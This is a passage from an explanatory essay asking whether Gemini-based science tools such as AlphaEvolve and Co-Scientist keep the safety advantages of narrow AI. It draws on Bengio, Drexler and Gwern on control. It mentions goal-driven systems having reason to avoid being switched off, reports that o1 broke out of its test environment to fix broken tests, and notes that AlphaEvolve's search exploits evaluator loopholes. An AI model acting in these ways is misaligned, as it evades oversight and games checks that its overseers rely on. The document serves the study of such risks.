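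Aguirre's essay came out in March 2025, two months before AlphaEvolve, but it recommends a similar design. He describes a "composite system" in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. The whole system may be very general and very capable, provided that no single component is close to AGI. AlphaEvolve's loop fits this description well, but Gemini may be too close to AGI to meet the condition on components. Aguirre already thought that OpenAI's o3, with tools and a scaffold, might count as expert-level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, and the Gemini models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

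Aguirre acknowledges the main difficulty in a note. Pushing hard on any one of the three properties, he writes, tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Gemini already has the generality and much of the capability, and a fairly short program can supply the autonomy. Aguirre also writes that an expert system in a dangerous subject such as virology should probably face stricter rules, even if it is narrow and passive.

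Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his co-authors distinguish AI systems by their agency, which they break into three parts: the actions available to a system, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. A chess program pursues a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that labels pictures by what they most probably show has no such preference, but it would have one if its makers arbitrarily gave one label twice the weight of another.

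Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three parts to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing one should prevent most of that danger. Their proposal, called Scientist AI, would have broad knowledge but no goals, and could do almost nothing except answer questions. One component would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is true. For example, if an explanation depends on three claims, and the probabilities that each is true, given the ones before it, are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability that the whole explanation is true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36.

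Co-Scientist works differently from Scientist AI, despite the similar name. Its Elo ratings rank hypotheses but don't estimate how likely each one is to be true. Its agents also work towards a research goal over many rounds, the kind of behaviour Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

The proposal plausibly assumes that a system can suggest a hypothesis or design a good experiment without having goals of its own. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with the three-step loop above. They would have another copy of the system estimate the risk of each question and answer, and block those above a set threshold. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. They also see a place for narrow agents whose abilities are limited enough, such as one that operates a drug-discovery robot. DeepMind's fusion controller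 seems to be an agent of this kind.

Both tests mainly concern AI that escapes control, and a broad system that takes no action may well be acceptable by that standard. But it could still be misused, because a would-be poisoner can carry out its instructions without an agent. DeepMind's experts worried about what Deep Think could tell a human attacker, and keeping it passive would not have reduced that risk much.

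### Can a general model provide limited services?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a part. If the collection could also develop new services on request, it could do almost anything. People could then use general intelligence without any single system having to be a general agent with plans of its own.

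The case for this is strongest on control. A system with an open-ended goal can nearly always use more money, more computers and more time, so it has a reason to acquire them and to avoid being switched off. A system that has to finish one task on time and within a budget does better by using less. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares AI services to the organisations that build spacecraft. Some teams draw up plans, managers choose among them, other teams carry out limited tasks, and inspectors look for problems. Nobody has to trust every part, because the parts compete with and criticise each other.

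Drexler had expected each service to need its own specialised system. In his 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he noted that one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and he took this as a sign that general abilities make it easier to fill specialised roles. On this view, the model that AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist share matters much less than how tightly each task is limited and who checks the work.

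AlphaEvolve is close to what Drexler had in mind. It has a fixed budget, the evaluator is separate from the model, and people decide what to do with the result. Co-Scientist and Aletheia also have critics, but those critics are Gemini too. Drexler's safeguard depends on variety among the parts, which he thinks developers can create through training or even through different prompts. On the Erdős problems, most of Aletheia's approved answers that experts graded were wrong, which suggests that different prompts may not create enough variety.

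A bigger problem is that people may want agents anyway. Drexler saw no compelling advantage in them, but by 2023 he conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them.

In Drexler's model, scientific systems can advance general AI. He counts AI research as one of the services, and he considers automating it the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. No system would have to modify itself for this to happen. AlphaEvolve performed a small, limited service of this type when it sped up Gemini's training.

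### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gives one economic and one technical reason for doubting that tool AIs will stay tools.

The economic reason is that people slow a system down. If a person takes up half the time needed to make a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. A similar limit applies to Co-Scientist. If it takes two days to produce a hypothesis and the laboratory takes four weeks to test it, making Co-Scientist instantaneous would save two days out of 30, or about 7 per cent. To save much more, Google would have to automate the laboratory, which it was working on by late 2026.

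The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop, while a tool has to use the data it is given. Gwern also argues that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to solve harder problems also makes them more persistent and more like agents. It cites o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

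The proof compares the best possible systems and ignores the resources they need. AlphaGenome takes less than a second to assess a mutation, and being able to send email as well probably wouldn't make it more useful to a geneticist. Google built agents that look up AlphaFold 2's predictions rather than turning AlphaFold 2 itself into an agent. So Gwern was largely right about where whole systems were heading, although the specialised networks inside them stayed as they were.

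The two meanings of "narrow" therefore matter in practice. A company that wanted AlphaFold 2 to act on its own would have to build most of a new system around it, but with a confined Gemini it would only have to change the scaffold. This makes it much easier for commercial pressure to bring about the change. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

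### Testing a system that has no defined task

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to general AI on other grounds. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

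AlphaFold 2 has one defined task, so a competition that tests that task covers nearly all of what it can do. Gemini's testers can't list everything it might do, so the Frontier Safety Framework lists harms instead, and the testers look for the abilities that would lead to them. This is sensible, but it can miss any harm that isn't on the list.

In a February 2026 interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, Gebru criticised the "one giant model" approach. She argued that it creates new problems in systems that used to serve more specific purposes, and that it discourages research on methods that need fewer resources. Google's decision to pool its researchers and computing power behind Gemini is a clear example of this approach, though some of its later science produced specialised models, such as AlphaGenome 2 and WeatherNext 3.

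Gebru and Torres also trace the ambition to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) names them among several sceptics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. The point about testing does not depend on this history.

A defined task doesn't require a specialised model. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, a general model, but it has a task, a score and a budget. Engineers can therefore test it much as they would test other software, even though they can't test everything Gemini might do elsewhere. Defining a task doesn't make a system harmless, though, and researchers have used DNA models to design working viruses.

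*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) asks researchers to be specific about what they want to achieve, and to support several approaches to several worthwhile aims. A laboratory could follow this advice by using Gemini to pursue a concrete scientific goal. DeepMind did something similar for years, when every project in Kohli's team had such a goal.

### The four properties in five systems

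The safer-path argument relies on a system having limited abilities, producing output that people can check, taking only limited actions and not advancing general AI. The Gemini-based systems vary considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| System | Limited ability | Checkable output | Limited action | No gain to general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | **Yes.** The network accepts only protein data and produces only structures and confidence scores. | **Mostly.** CASP measured its accuracy, but confirming any one structure takes an experiment. | **Yes.** It produces a file, and a scientist decides what to do with it. | **Mostly.** The network can't improve Gemini, though one of its developers later worked on Gemini's coding. |
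| AlphaEvolve | **Only by confinement.** The scaffold asks for code, but Gemini can do much more. | **Yes, if the evaluator is sound.** A program scores every candidate, though the search sometimes exploits loopholes. | **Mostly.** It runs code that Gemini wrote, but within a fixed loop. | **No.** It shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. |
| Co-Scientist | **Barely.** It needs Gemini's broad knowledge, and mainly safety screening limits what users can ask. | **Slowly.** Laboratories can test a hypothesis, but this may take weeks or years. | **Less than before.** The first version wrote proposals, while the 2026 extension runs code and has designed a process for a reactor. | **Partly.** It designed a way for models to give better medical answers. |
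| Aletheia | **Only by confinement.** The scaffold asks for mathematics, but Deep Think can do much more. | **Partly.** Experts can check a proof, but its own verifier passes many wrong ones. | **Mostly.** It searches the web and writes proofs. | **Unclear.** Training on proofs may improve Gemini's reasoning elsewhere, but nobody has published a test that isolates the effect. |
| Gemini with specialised tools | **No.** It adds the abilities of the specialised models to those of a general one. | **Partly.** Tests cover the specialised models, but not how well the agent chooses and interprets them. | **No.** It takes many steps on its own, and Google plans to have Gemini direct laboratory robots. | **Unclear.** Practice with scientific tools could make Gemini a better agent in general, but Google has published no measurement. |

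These judgements apply to the systems as people normally use them. A determined user could get around some of the limits, especially those that depend on confinement.

No Gemini-based system is limited in ability in the way AlphaFold 2 is, but some of AlphaFold 2's other narrow properties remain. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier to check than AlphaFold's structures, and Aletheia takes hardly any more action than AlphaFold does. Gemini with specialised tools differs most from AlphaFold 2, even though it may use AlphaFold's predictions.

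### Is the difference gone?

One could conclude that narrow and general AI no longer differ, because a general model can do the work of both. "Narrow" would then describe only how someone is using Gemini at the time.

A general model underneath would defeat the safer-path argument only if two of that argument's premises failed across science. The first is that narrow systems can solve many of the problems people care about. The second is that these systems have limited abilities, produce output that can be checked, and can take only limited actions.

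General models have taken over most of the work in mathematics, which gives the claim some support. Google still relies on specialised models in biology and weather forecasting, so those fields don't support it. One of these models, AlphaGenome, can't help anyone break into a computer, however they prompt it. If narrow systems remain the best way to predict the effect of a mutation, both premises still hold for that problem.

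The claim also leaves out how much a scaffold can change. Gemini's answers in an ordinary conversation come with no reliable check, but AlphaEvolve scores every program. Two systems can therefore share a model and still differ in how often their mistakes go unnoticed.

However, the model inside AlphaEvolve is no narrower than the one in a chatbot. Someone who stole Gemini's weights would have a general model, even if Google had been using it for a narrow task such as finding better ways to pack hexagons.

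### Has anything important changed?

The opposite claim is that AlphaEvolve is DeepMind's old method with a better source of ideas. A program still scores the results, and people still choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer. Aguirre and Bengio would both add that the worst scenarios require a system with more autonomy.

This claim rescues the safer-path argument only if the Gemini-based systems satisfy both the premise about limited ability, checking and action and the premise that building them brings general AI no closer. AlphaEvolve does well on checking and fairly well on action, but it limits Gemini's ability only by confinement. It fails the second premise because Google has measured a small contribution from AlphaEvolve to Gemini's training.

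A defender can reply that Google would have built Gemini anyway, for its search engine, its app and its programming customers. Once the model exists and the public can use it, running AlphaEvolve on it adds very little danger, while the scientific benefits are real. This is a good argument for using Gemini in science, and perhaps for using it much more.

But the safer-path argument is different, because it compares two routes. On the first, people build systems for particular scientific problems and get many of the benefits of AI without building general AI. On the second, they build general AI and accept its dangers. AlphaFold 2 belonged to the first route, because it would have worked just as well if nobody had trained a large language model. Google's scientific systems that need Gemini belong to the second, even if every one of them were harmless, because people have to build Gemini to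 get their benefits.

The argument is stronger for problems such as circle packing, where a small model does about as well as Gemini, because scientists could get those results without anyone building a frontier model.

The safety claim has also become harder to check. Anyone can look at what AlphaFold 2 accepts and produces and confirm that it won't help plan an attack. To confirm the same about AlphaEvolve's model, they would have to judge Google's controls on Gemini itself, and for much of that they have to rely on what Google says.
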